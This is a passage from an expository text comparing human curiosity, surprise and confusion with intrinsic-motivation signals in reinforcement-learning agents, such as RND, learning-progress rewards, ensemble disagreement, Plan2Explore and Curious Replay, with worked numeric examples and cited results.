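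Suppose the lists have two numbers and the target's output for bare floor is (0.3, −1.2). An untrained predictor gives (0.9, −0.4), so the bonus is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After thousands of images of floor, it gives (0.3, −1.1), and the bonus is 0.01. When the magenta ball appears, the target's output is (1.5, 0.2). The predictor has trained only on floor and gives (0.5, −0.8), so the bonus rises to 2. The numbers in the lists mean nothing and are useful only because the predictor can't match them without training on similar images.

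RND measures unfamiliarity rather than violated expectations. Despite its name, the predictor doesn't forecast what comes next. It receives the image on which its error is measured, without the previous state or the agent's action. An agent might know three rooms well, along with a door that has always led from the first to the second. If the door one day leads to the third, a forward model makes a large error, while RND gives almost no bonus because the third room is already familiar. RND would respond to the unknown animal at the zoo but could miss a familiar thing in an unexpected place.

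A novelty bonus also shrinks each time the agent revisits a room, whereas a key is worth the same number of points in every game. Burda and colleagues therefore gave the value network two outputs, or heads, one estimating future task reward and the other future bonus, and the algorithm adds the two estimates. This allowed them to treat death differently for each. Task reward stops counting when the game ends, because otherwise the agent might collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again. Bonuses from later games still count, because an agent that lost all future novelty by dying would avoid dangerous jumps.

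RND's success on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 stood out because agents without curiosity did very badly on that game. Nagel notes that MuZero, which is superhuman at chess, scored no points on the game after a million rounds of training. Later agents have scored far higher than RND did.

RND uses its two value heads only in training, so they don't act as two separate motives in the trained agent. The policy receives neither the bonus nor the value estimates, and a frozen agent behaves identically without them. By the five questions, RND is as local as the plain prediction-error bonus.

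### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's other proposal of 1991 was to reward improvement. In the simplest version, which Bhaskara and Wang set out, the reward is

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ is the world model's error on a transition before a training step and $e_{\text{after}}$ is its error on the same transition after that step. If the error on a learnable transition falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3. Now take a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is then always 0.25. It was 0.25 before training and is 0.25 afterwards, so the agent earns nothing.

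| What the agent is looking at | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something it is learning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Random pixels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Something it has mastered | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Something too hard for it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Something it is forgetting, or that has changed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

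Rewarding learning progress fits the human evidence much better than rewarding raw prediction error does. The reward follows an inverted U, with none for material the agent has mastered or cannot learn and some for material in between. It also resembles interest more than curiosity, because the agent has no particular question and the reward continues for as long as it keeps learning about the subject.

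Measuring progress is harder than the table suggests. Suppose the random pixel comes up white and one training step moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. The error on that white pixel falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, which looks like progress. But if the next pixel is black, the error will be about 0.30, so the model has learned nothing. Comparing errors over a longer period avoids this problem but creates another. Nagel quotes a warning from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan about a robot that watches a leaf blowing in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error falls sharply because the wall is easy to predict, so a naive measure rewards it for looking away from the leaf. Errors have to be compared between similar situations, and it is difficult to define which situations count as similar.

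Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, avoids the comparison by means of a sum. Suppose that over the whole of training the error on one transition goes 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1. The improvements are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and together they make 0.7, which is simply the first error minus the last. If early and late improvements count equally, the total that a visit will contribute is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain at the end:

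$$r \approx e_{\text{now}} - \bar{e}_{\text{end}}$$

The bar marks an average, because the error that remains on a random transition can vary from visit to visit.

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each training step. Its task is easier than modelling the world, since it has to learn only how hard each transition is to predict. In the grid where half the cells show random patterns, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps getting rewarded for visiting those cells, so it keeps returning and the critic gets the data to correct the estimate.

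The table shows how far several agents' world models were from predicting the learnable half of that grid at the end.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error above the true noise level, which the experimenters supplied | 1.74 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
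| RND, applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
| Raw error | 7.11 |

One-step progress did much better than raw error but worse than random movement. RND did badly when its input was the random patterns, because each pattern is new and so the reward never fades. It did well when its input was the agent's position on the grid, because positions soon become familiar.

Curiosity-Critic rewards the agent for how much remains to be learned from a transition, which is no longer progress in the original sense. If a transition has an error of 0.8 and none of it is irreducible, the reward is 0.8, even if the next training step will reduce the error by only 0.3. The reward is therefore forward-looking, like the expected learning that predicted adults' curiosity in the mines. The irreducible error also includes whatever this particular model can't learn, so a pattern that is regular but too complex for the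 model earns no more reward than noise. That would explain why people with no hope of understanding something lose interest in it. But the critic computes its estimate from transitions that the agent has already made. The estimate might generalise to a similar transition, but nothing in the critic represents the contents of the envelope as missing.

### Zero progress and boredom

Schmidhuber connected curiosity with boredom from the beginning, and Nagel describes two of his examples. A screen of white noise is boring because there is nothing to learn from it, and a dark room is boring because one learns everything about it at once. Both have zero progress in the table of errors above.

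A reward of zero isn't the same as boredom, though, because people find boredom unpleasant and want to escape it, while zero is only the absence of reward. An agent can still learn to leave something that stops giving reward. If its value estimate is 0.3 and it receives 0, the reward prediction error is −0.3, and the update makes the actions that led there less likely. This effect fades as the estimate falls to zero. After that, the agent leaves only if something else gives more reward. If nothing does, it has no reason to leave, whereas Hsee and Ruan's participants, in a similar position, gave themselves electric shocks.

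The agent makes zero learning progress both on something it has mastered and on something far too hard, but people are bored by the first and confused by the second. In the memories that people reported to Noordewier and Gocłowska, boredom was linked with what is familiar and simple, and confusion with what is complex.

Negative progress is even stranger. If the error rises because the world has changed, a signed reward pushes the agent away from the change, whereas a person would be surprised and start looking for a cause. Rewarding the absolute size of the change in error would fix this, but it would also reward the agent for forgetting, which raises the error too.

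The removal test gives a strange result for learning progress. When an experimenter freezes the weights, the model's error on a given transition can't fall, so progress is zero everywhere. If zero progress were boredom, the whole world would become boring to the agent at that moment, yet its behaviour doesn't change.

### Twenty-four drives in one agent

These signals are difficult to compare when each comes with a different agent. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea put six of them into the same simple agent and tested it in generated mazes. Some mazes had random passages, or rooms that agents kept returning to because one-way connections led there from other parts of the maze. Information gain, a reward for how much an observation changes the agent's model, was nearly always best for finding every place and for learning an accurate model. Novelty was best for spreading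 visits evenly. An agent that combined the two came close to the best on all three measures.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested curious agents in a grid with lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which the agent slipped at random. Agents seeking novelty and agents seeking information gain were both drawn to the ice. The information-gain agent that used a simple table of states explored most thoroughly, but it often slid into the lava while trying to predict the ice. In the Dreamer version, "information gain" is the difference between prior and posterior. This measures a change of belief about the present scene and stays large wherever outcomes are random, so a high value need not mean that the agent has learned more about how the environment works.

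The largest comparison, by Keller and colleagues, covers 24 drives in three families. The curiosity drives reward the agent for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, the entropy drives for reaching states that are rare in its past experience, and the competency drives for having reliable effects on the world. Each agent first explored with only its drive as reward. A separate actor then learned a task entirely inside the world model, and its score measured how useful the collected experience was.

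Each bonus module takes the world model's recurrent state as input. Training a network normally also adjusts any network that feeds it, but here a stopped gradient blocks those corrections from reaching the world model. The drive therefore affects what the agent sees without directly changing how the world model represents it. This makes the comparison fair, since any difference must come from where the agents went. The drive is also narrower than human curiosity. Liquin and colleagues cite evidence that older children and adults remember facts better when they were curious about them, but in these agents, a high curiosity score doesn't strengthen what the world model learns from that moment.

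In 25 simulated movement tasks, where the agent sensed its own joints, many drives did as well after a million steps of exploration as an agent trained on the task itself. Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools from them, was harder. The agent saw the game as images, and after five million steps the best drive reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error, measured in the world model's recurrent state, did very well there, while many entropy and competency drives did no better than random exploration.

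Keller and colleagues also averaged the gains from pretraining across nine settings, which shows whether refinements pay off.

| Drive | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% |
| ICM (prediction error in features tied to the agent's actions) | 12.8% |
| C-TeC (another special feature space) | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% |
| MAX (a more elaborate use of an ensemble) | 18.0% |
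| CIG (more elaborate still) | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up (RND multiplied by novelty within the episode) | 23.8% |

Most refinements hurt performance. The exception was the short-term memory for novelty that Never Give Up added, which helped most in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice at the game itself, an agent that had first explored with Never Give Up's novelty drive scored 15.8. An agent starting from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

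The success of plain prediction error is consistent with the noisy-television results. Craftax rewards agents for discovering new things to make, and none of the test worlds was built around an unlearnable distraction. When an agent can learn to predict most of what it can't yet predict, prediction error and expected learning are nearly the same.

A drive that explores well does not necessarily resemble an animal's. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 drives, each trained in a simulated fruit fly, with the turning behaviour and brain recordings of real flies. A competency drive that learns a set of distinguishable behaviours matched best, ahead of every curiosity drive. But Keller and colleagues report that a drive with two timescales of novelty reproduced the exploration and brain activity of zebrafish, so different animals may explore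 for different reasons.

### Nagel's case for surprise as reward

Nagel defends the traditional view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and uses curious agents as evidence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most basic form of learning corrects prediction errors, so creatures gain knowledge when events surprise them.
2. For a curious creature, surprise works as a reward. It therefore learns to seek situations that have surprised it before.
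3. Seeking surprise speeds up the gain of knowledge, which helps animals to survive, so evolution favoured it.
4. So what curiosity aims at is knowledge, and surprise is the signal that keeps it on course.

The last step relies on an analogy with thirst. Neurons in the forebrain measure changes in ion concentration, but thirst serves to keep the whole body hydrated. Surprise likewise marks a gain in knowledge but is not itself the goal. An animal can seek knowledge without a concept of knowledge, just as it can drink without a concept of hydration, so the view avoids Carruthers's objection that animals can't represent their own knowledge.

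Nagel uses "knowledge" in a strict sense, in which one can know something only if it is true. She argues that trained agents have knowledge in this sense. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, ranks one move above another because that move leads to more wins in similar positions. If it didn't, further training would have changed the ranking. AlphaZero gets reward only for winning, so knowledge doesn't require curiosity.

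Nagel also uses the strict sense to argue against Carruthers, who now holds that a belief that answers the question can satisfy curiosity. She replies that if any answer will do, a false one satisfies curiosity as well as a true one. Curiosity would then make animals decisive without making them right, so it would be harder to see why evolution favoured it.

The most serious objection to Nagel's view is that rewarding surprise and rewarding knowledge lead to different behaviour. Nagel accepts that agents get stuck on coin flips and random channel changes, and gives several reasons why animals mostly don't. Animals rarely encounter such devices, and self-awareness may steer people away from them. She adds that static isn't surprising, because nobody expects any particular pattern. That is true of surprise on the contrast model, but static still produces the prediction errors that reward the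 agents she cites. Her main reply is that creatures learn through reward to pass up small surprises now for larger ones later. Clicking a yellow pen shows whether that pen is live, which creates expectations that later clicks could violate, whereas a coin toss creates no such expectations.

A simple calculation counts against this reply. Suppose each toss of a coin yields 1 bit of surprise, and each further step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99. Tossing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 bits, while a maze that holds 50 bits of learnable surprise is worth at most 50. Because only learnable surprises run out, a creature that valued surprise itself should end up tossing coins. To avoid that, its reward must leave out the irreducible part of surprise, as Curiosity-Critic's does. Such a reward is closer to knowledge than to surprise, which arguably supports Nagel's conclusion but defeats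 the second step of her argument.

Nagel's account is compatible with the finding that surprise hardly predicted adults' curiosity in the experiments with mines and candy machines. Those experiments measured surprise at the outcome that prompted the question, whereas on her account the reward is the surprise that comes with the answer. Before the answer arrives, its expected surprisal is exactly the uncertainty about the bandit, which did predict curiosity well. It is harder for her account to explain why, in the first experiment, expected learning about the mine predicted curiosity even better. The answer was whether the bandit was present, and it was useful for learning about the mine.

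Another difficulty is that a reward for surprise doesn't depend on which question the surprise answers. Someone who wants to know who won the election won't be satisfied by an equally surprising fact about octopuses, but an agent that gets a reward of 2 bits for either has no reason to prefer one. Nagel's account therefore describes the rats that explore fresh bedding, and perhaps interest in general, better than it describes the person looking at the envelope. To cover her too, the account would have to tie the reward to one question, and none of the bonuses in this section does that.

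## Confusion and ensemble disagreement

Confusion is a state in which conflicting or unconnected information blocks understanding. Someone curious about a sealed envelope is missing a piece of information, whereas a confused person may have plenty that doesn't fit together. Suppose one page of an assembly manual calls for four screws in a bracket and another calls for six. The reader can't go on until she works out which page to trust, or whether the pages describe different brackets. D'Mello and Graesser, who study students' emotions during learning, trace confusion to impasses, contradictions, interrupted plans and novelty too extreme to comprehend.

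Someone who has never opened the manual also doesn't know the number of screws, but she is ignorant rather than confused, and would probably believe whichever page she read first. The reader of both pages is surprised when she reaches the second. If she could see that the first page was a misprint, she would correct her belief and the surprise would pass. She is confused because she can't tell which page is wrong. Confusion also differs from curiosity because a single fact can end curiosity, while one more fact, such as a diagram that shows five screws, can make confusion worse.

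### Being sure and being wrong

In *Surprised–Curious–Confused*, Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge 20 trivia statements true or false. Some were popular errors, such as the claim that chameleons match their colour to their environment. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and learned whether they were right. They then rated from 1 to 5 how surprised, curious and confused they felt. At the end of the first study, the researchers asked participants how much they wanted an explanation of each wrong answer. In the second study, participants could request an explanation on the spot. In the third, they were offered up to three pieces of information after both right and wrong answers.

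People were most confused when they had been sure of an answer that turned out to be wrong. When their confidence in a wrong answer was one standard deviation higher, their confusion was 0.50 to 0.60 standard deviations higher, depending on the study. The figures were similar for surprise (0.50 to 0.67) and lower for curiosity (0.15 to 0.40). Someone who guesses wrongly doesn't know the right answer any more than someone who was sure of a wrong one, so confusion isn't simply a response to ignorance.

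The table shows how the ratings were linked after wrong answers in the model Vogl and colleagues fitted. Each figure is how many standard deviations the second quantity rises when the first rises by one standard deviation, with the model's other influences on the second held constant.

| Link | Study 1 (102 people) | Study 2 (373) | Study 3 (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence to surprise | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
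| Surprise to curiosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Surprise to confusion | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Confidence directly to curiosity | −0.06 (unreliable) | 0.01 (unreliable) | 0.02 (unreliable) |
| Confidence directly to confusion | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Curiosity to exploration | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Confusion to exploration | 0.11 | 0.03 (unreliable) | 0.10 |

Confidence was linked to curiosity only through surprise, but it also had a direct link to confusion. Perhaps people keep a firmly held belief even after being told it is wrong, so the conflict lasts longer than the surprise. Shame, which Vogl and colleagues measured for comparison in the last two studies, depended mostly on whether the answer was wrong and much less on confidence.

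Curiosity predicted exploration two to five times as strongly as confusion did. The second study was unlikely to detect an effect of confusion, because participants asked for the explanation after 96% of their wrong answers. To get a better estimate, *Surprise, Curiosity, and Confusion Promote Knowledge Exploration* (Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues, 2019) repeated the third study with 169 people online and about 80 in a laboratory. In both new samples the effect of confusion was positive but too small to be reliable. When these samples were pooled with the original study, the effect was reliable, with an estimate of 0.079 compared with 0.330 for curiosity.

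These are correlations, and participants rated all the emotions at the same moment, so the data can't show that surprise came before confusion. The confusion was also mild, averaging between 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5 after wrong answers. In most of the studies, participants could get an explanation with one click.

### When confusion leads to learning

In Silvia's account, a confused person doesn't expect to understand, but that expectation may turn out to be wrong. D'Mello and Graesser, in *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, propose a model in which a student absorbed in a task becomes confused when she reaches an impasse. She becomes absorbed again if she resolves it by thinking, and otherwise becomes frustrated and eventually bored.

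*Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) reports two experiments in which learners discussed scientific reasoning in three-way conversations. The underlying theory predicts that confusion helps if it is of a suitable kind and the learner resolves it. Vogl and colleagues cite the work as evidence that confusion can improve performance, and offer the plausible explanation that getting past an impasse takes effort and active thought. Later research on how confusion and frustration relate to learning has had mixed results.

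Confusion seems both to put people off and to make them curious. Noordewier and Gocłowska's participants mostly wanted to get away from the confusing episodes they recalled, yet confusion was also among the emotions linked with wanting to find out more. Vogl and colleagues suggest that confusion motivates people who expect to resolve it and discourages those who don't, so that its average effect is close to zero. They didn't measure these expectations, so this is still a guess. Personality may also matter, since Noordewier and Gocłowska cite work by Fayn, Silvia and others in which interest and confusion occurred together in people who were open to complexity.

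### Five predictions for one event

An agent can compute a conflict of its own, between several models of the same world. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, borrowed the idea from methods that choose which examples a person should label for a program, by picking those on which a committee of models disagrees. Ensemble disagreement works as follows:

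1. The designers set up five forward models and give each one different random starting weights. Each model has to predict features of the next state from the current state and action.
2. As the agent explores, each model trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The samples overlap but aren't identical.
3. For a given state and action, all five models make a prediction. The bonus is the variance of these predictions, meaning their average squared distance from their mean.
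4. The policy learns from this bonus as it would from any other reward.

For $K$ models, the bonus is

$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar f$ is the mean of all the predictions.

Suppose five models predict a pixel that will be black (0) or white (1), and their predictions are 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.16, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the variance is 0.34/5 = 0.068. Some versions divide by $K-1$ instead, which gives 0.085, but the same situations still earn more reward.

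The models disagree most where the agent has little data, because their predictions there still depend heavily on their random starting weights. With more data, the predictions converge. If the pixel is always white, all five approach 1, and both their variance and their squared error fall to 0. If the pixel is random, all five settle on 0.5, so their variance falls to 0 but their squared error stays at 0.25.

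An agent rewarded for disagreement therefore gets less and less reward from watching a noisy television. If each model predicted the average of its own sample of $n$ frames, the variance across their predictions would be about $0.25/n$, or 0.01 after 25 frames and 0.0001 after 2,500.

Pathak and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After many examples, the prediction-error bonus was still higher for the 1s, but disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both. They also tested the method on a robot arm with objects on a table. After 700 interactions, the arm touched objects it had never encountered in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm with a prediction-error bonus. However, the last two arms compared differed in how they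 learned as well as in their bonus. The variance doesn't depend on the outcome, so the disagreement arm could calculate directly how to adjust its actions to raise the bonus, while the prediction-error arm had to learn by trial and error.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Before an agent knows anything about a pixel, it can't tell whether the pixel is random or merely unfamiliar. Reducible uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, and irreducible uncertainty is the part due to randomness in the world. Researchers also call them epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, relate disagreement to them through expected information gain:

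$$G = H(h) - H(h \mid w)$$

Here $G$ is the information the agent can expect to gain from a given action in a given state, $h$ is the features of the next image, $w$ is the unknown weights of the right model, and $H$ is entropy, the average surprisal. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was right, so the difference is what the agent can still learn.

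If each of the five predictions is read as a probability that the pixel will be white, their mean is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The individual models are less uncertain. A prediction of 0.1 or 0.9 leaves 0.47 bits, 0.4 or 0.6 leaves 0.97, and 0.5 leaves 1, for an average of 0.78 across the five models. The reducible part is the difference, 0.22 bits. Once all five models predict 0.5 for a random screen, the total and the average are both 1 bit, so nothing is left to learn. Sekar and colleagues assume that the irreducible part is the same everywhere, in which case only the spread of the predictions matters, and variance is a convenient stand-in for it.

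Disagreement is an imperfect measure of reducible uncertainty because it detects ignorance only where the models are wrong in different ways. If all five models predict 0.1 for a pixel that is always white, their variance is zero, even though more data would remove their entire error.

### Planning to reach disagreement

The prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for finding something it couldn't predict, but by then the agent has already seen it and may have little left to learn there. Disagreement needs no outcome, so an agent can estimate it for places it hasn't reached. Sekar and colleagues built an agent on this idea, called Plan2Explore, using an earlier version of Dreamer. It repeats four steps:

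1. The world model trains on all the experience collected so far, beginning with a few random episodes.
2. Five small networks train on the same experience. Each takes the world model's state and an action, and predicts the features of the next image.
3. The world model simulates sequences of states and actions. At each simulated step, the variance of the five predictions serves as the reward, and the exploration actor learns to choose actions that maximise the total.
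4. The actor acts in the real environment and collects new experience, which reduces the disagreement wherever it goes.

Suppose a familiar corridor leads to a room the agent has never entered. The step along the corridor has a disagreement of 0.01, and the step through the door has 0.2. A nearby corner gives 0.07 at once and nothing afterwards. Ignoring the small discount, the corridor is worth 0.21 and the corner 0.07, so the actor learns to walk down the corridor even though its first step has less disagreement than the corner.

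Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated movement tasks, seen only as images. The agent explored without any task reward, then learned each task inside its world model. It did almost as well as an agent that received the task reward throughout, and better than a version that could look only one step beyond its stored experience. When ordinary Dreamer was trained to make a simulated cheetah run forward, the data it collected were of little use for learning to run backward or flip, while Plan2Explore's data worked for all of these tasks. Keller and colleagues used the same basic method to compare 24 drives.

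### Why disagreement is a poor match for confusion

An ensemble's disagreement is about an event that hasn't happened yet, while confusion usually follows an event. This difference matters for the errors that confused people most in the trivia studies. Before the feedback, someone who is sure that chameleons match their surroundings is like an ensemble whose members all make the same wrong prediction, so disagreement is at its lowest just before a person would become confused.

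Disagreement can rise after an event, but it then measures uncertainty about what comes next. Once the magenta ball appears, the agent's state includes the ball, and the five models may disagree about what will happen if the agent pushes it. The models don't compare the ball with the bare floor that they would have predicted. Training could also split them. If all five had predicted 0.1 and the pixel turned out white, the models whose samples included that frame would move towards 1 while the others didn't change. This disagreement would last only until the others caught up.

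Ensemble disagreement also differs from confusion in where the conflict occurs. Suppose one person reads only the page with four screws and another reads only the page with six. They disagree, but neither is confused. Someone who reads both pages is confused because she sees that the two claims conflict. The models in an ensemble are like the two separate readers. They don't receive one another's predictions, so none of them has access to the conflict. Only the variance formula uses all five predictions, and it outputs a single number that doesn't show which ones conflicted.

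Human confusion may also start when separate parts of the brain reach different conclusions. But a confused person can usually say what doesn't fit and use this to work on the problem, whereas Plan2Explore uses the variance only to train the actor.

Contradictory evidence also fails to make an ensemble disagree. Suppose the models learn to predict the number of screws from the name of the bracket, and both pages appear equally often in their data. Every model minimises squared error by predicting five, the average of the two pages' numbers. The variance between models is then zero, although a person would be confused. The variance is high for a bracket that appears nowhere in the data, where a person would be ignorant rather than confused. This suggests that disagreement corresponds better to curiosity than to confusion, since it estimates how much the agent could learn by going somewhere.

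The disagreement bonus also affects behaviour differently from human confusion. It attracts the agent to uncertain places, however slim the chance of understanding them. Confusion can drive people away, apparently depending on whether they expect to resolve it. Reversing the bonus's sign would turn it into a penalty, but the penalty would always repel the agent. To behave more like people, an agent would need the sign to depend on its chance of resolving the uncertainty.

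### What a confused agent would need

To be confused about the bracket, a robot building furniture from the faulty manual would first have to keep both readings, four screws and six, rather than average them into five. It would also need a process that recognises that the readings concern the same bracket and can't both be right. The result would have to reach whatever controls the robot's actions, so that the robot stops inserting screws and does something that could settle the question, such as counting the holes. An estimate of its chances of settling the question would then determine whether it keeps trying or moves on to another part.

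If the policy received all five of an ensemble's predictions, it could respond to how they differ, which would supply part of this. But the predictions would still differ mostly because of a lack of data, and they would still agree on contradictory pages.

### Computing disagreement at run time

Sekar and colleagues designed Plan2Explore to act with a learned policy instead of planning online, so it uses simulated sequences only to train that policy. If an experimenter freezes the weights and deletes the ensemble, the agent's actions stay the same. By the removal test, its disagreement is as local as the other bonuses, which is one reason such agents can be slow to approach a new object.

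A different design could compute disagreement at run time. At every step, the agent would simulate several sequences of actions, add up the disagreement along each, and carry out the first action of the sequence with the highest total. In the example above, it would head down the corridor because the total there is 0.21. Replacing the disagreement with a constant would leave the corridor and the corner tied, so task reward or chance would decide between them. Removing the signal could therefore change the frozen agent's behaviour, so the signal would no longer be a local bonus.

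This would also count as changing a plan before any weight update, which is what the fourth of the five questions asks about. The answers to the others would stay the same. Only the planner would use the signal, and the signal wouldn't redirect the agent's perception or determine what the agent remembers.

Run-time planning wouldn't make the agent confused either, since it would still seek out disagreement without access to what the models disagree about. Freezing the weights would also stop the ensemble from learning. The models would go on disagreeing after the agent visited the new room, and the planner would keep sending it back, unless the agent's recurrent state kept enough information about the room to change the predictions.

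## Agents in which the signal does more than add to reward

In some agents, a surprise-like signal helps determine what the agent learns from, what it stores, or when it drops a plan. Some of these signals pass the removal test because they change what a frozen agent does, but their effects can still be narrow. If a signal feeds only into memory, a surprising event changes what the agent remembers but not where it looks or what it plans to do. Redirecting the whole agent requires one signal that reaches several processes.

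### Choosing what to learn from

The agent that meets the magenta ball in the empty arena uses Plan2Explore, so its reward is ensemble disagreement. Kauvar and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, one in which the ball appeared after 500,000 steps and one in which it was there from the start. The agent saw the arena through a first-person camera and could push the ball by bumping into it. The main measure was the number of steps before the fifth bump.

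Animals approach a new object sooner if it appears in a place they already know, and Kauvar and colleagues confirmed this with mice. Plan2Explore did the opposite, taking ten times as long to interact with a ball when it appeared late rather than early. The agent had observed the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but its world model still simulated it badly, so its actor, which learns in simulation, had little incentive to approach.

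Their remedy, Curious Replay, leaves the reward alone and changes which stored steps the agent trains on. Each step $i$ in the buffer has a priority, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

Here $v_i$ is the number of times training had used the step before its latest use, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the world model's loss on the step, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Kauvar and colleagues set $c$ to 10,000 and both $\beta$ and $\alpha$ to 0.7. A new step enters the buffer with a priority of 100,000. The first term is 10,000 after one use, about 400 after ten and about 11 after twenty. For a loss of 100, the second term is 25.

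Suppose the 500,000 steps from before the ball have all settled at a priority of 25, and the agent has taken 1,000 steps since. The new steps then hold 100 million of the 112.5 million total priority, so the chance of drawing one is 89%, compared with about one in 500 under uniform sampling. In this example, the count outweighs the loss for a step's first 17 uses. Until then, the priority mainly reflects how few times the agent has trained on the step, which is closer to novelty than to surprise.

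With Curious Replay, the agent bumped into the ball for the fifth time within about 50,000 steps of the ball's appearance, more than six times faster than plain Plan2Explore. Kauvar and colleagues ran each kind of agent seven times. Agents that used only the loss term needed about 180,000 steps, and agents that used only the count term needed about 220,000. Choosing which steps to replay by the error in the agent's value estimates, the usual way to prioritise replay, helped only slightly and inconsistently. By 900,000 steps, all the agents had bumped into the ball about equally often.

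This comparison isolates the signal well because both agents kept learning and had the same kind of reward, and only the signal's influence on the choice of updates differed. For Curious Replay, the answer to the learning half of the third question is therefore yes, and the effect is large. The answer to the others is no, because a frozen agent doesn't train on its buffer.

Curious Replay also handles noise better than a prediction-error bonus. A bonus can send the agent to watch static, whereas Curious Replay can only make it train on static it has already recorded. When Kauvar and colleagues replaced the background of a walking task with a random image at every step, the agent did as well with Curious Replay as without it. On 20 unchanging control tasks, Curious Replay hardly affected the third generation of Dreamer but lowered the second generation's average score from 716 to 644, although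 they ran the second-generation version only twice. On Crafter, a survival game in which new tools keep opening up new things to do, it raised the third generation's score from 14.5 to 19.4.

### Feeding the bonus to the policy

The agent in *Never Give Up* computes its bonus by multiplying two measures of novelty. It starts each episode with an empty memory and stores a compact record of every observation. If the memory holds $n$ records like the current one, the first factor is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 for one record, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. The second factor comes from the RND error and lies between 1 and 5. An observation with four matching records and an RND factor of 3 earns a bonus of 1.5.

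The first factor falls as the agent moves around, because the count grows. The agent's bonus for a room therefore fades during a visit even when its weights are frozen, as a person's surprise does.

Because the network receives its last bonus as an input, the removal test could change a frozen agent's actions. It might not, because the network's recurrent part might estimate how familiar a place is from the images, without using the bonus. The agent was the first to score above zero in the Atari game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, but that result reflects the whole design and doesn't isolate the effect of this input.

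The network also takes the bonus weight as an input. With the weight at zero, the same network pursues only task reward, so changing one number can change the agent's goal without any learning. The novelty signal doesn't set the weight. If it did, the agent would have something much closer to a change of goal triggered by surprise. Both the learning rule and the policy use the bonus, so the answer to the fifth question is yes, but only minimally. The answer to the fourth question, about plans, depends on a removal test.

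### Choosing what to remember

In Schützwohl's experiments, people remembered the one word shown in white on black far better than the ordinary word next to it, although neither mattered for their task. Several recent agent designs similarly use surprise to select memories.

Titans, a 2025 memory for language models, is a neural network that keeps learning while the model is in use. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) reports that a surprise term controls each update. This term is the gradient of the memory's error, which measures how strongly the error responds to the input. Mouchon objects that such a memory loses whatever it stops rewriting, because new updates gradually overwrite the weights that hold old items. The memory also consists of weights, which complicates the removal test: an experimenter would have to freeze everything else and let those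 weights keep changing.

The robot memory in *Worth Remembering* stores short video clips instead. It works as follows:

1. A video network, already trained on a large body of footage, turns the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each number over the last 64 lists.
3. The surprise score is the average distance of the new numbers from their means, in standard deviations. A number with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 that comes in at 0.5 contributes 3.
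4. When the score peaks well above its usual level, the program stores eight frames from around that moment.

The system predicts only that the next moment will resemble the recent past. Its designers call the score Bayesian surprise, but they show that with this simple predictor it is equivalent to surprisal, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the new frame.

They tested the memory on seven recordings from a robot's outings. A language model answered questions about each recording, such as what colour hat the person who opened the door was wearing. The system kept 1.7% of the frames, and the comparison systems kept the same share, chosen at regular intervals or at random.

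| Memory | Correct answers | Error in place (m) | Error in time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the scene only | 71.1% | 41.8 | 1.79 |
| Map and regular clips | 76.1% | 40.3 | 1.94 |
| Map and random clips | 76.1% | 41.3 | 1.97 |
| Map and surprising clips | 79.6% | 36.6 | 1.51 |

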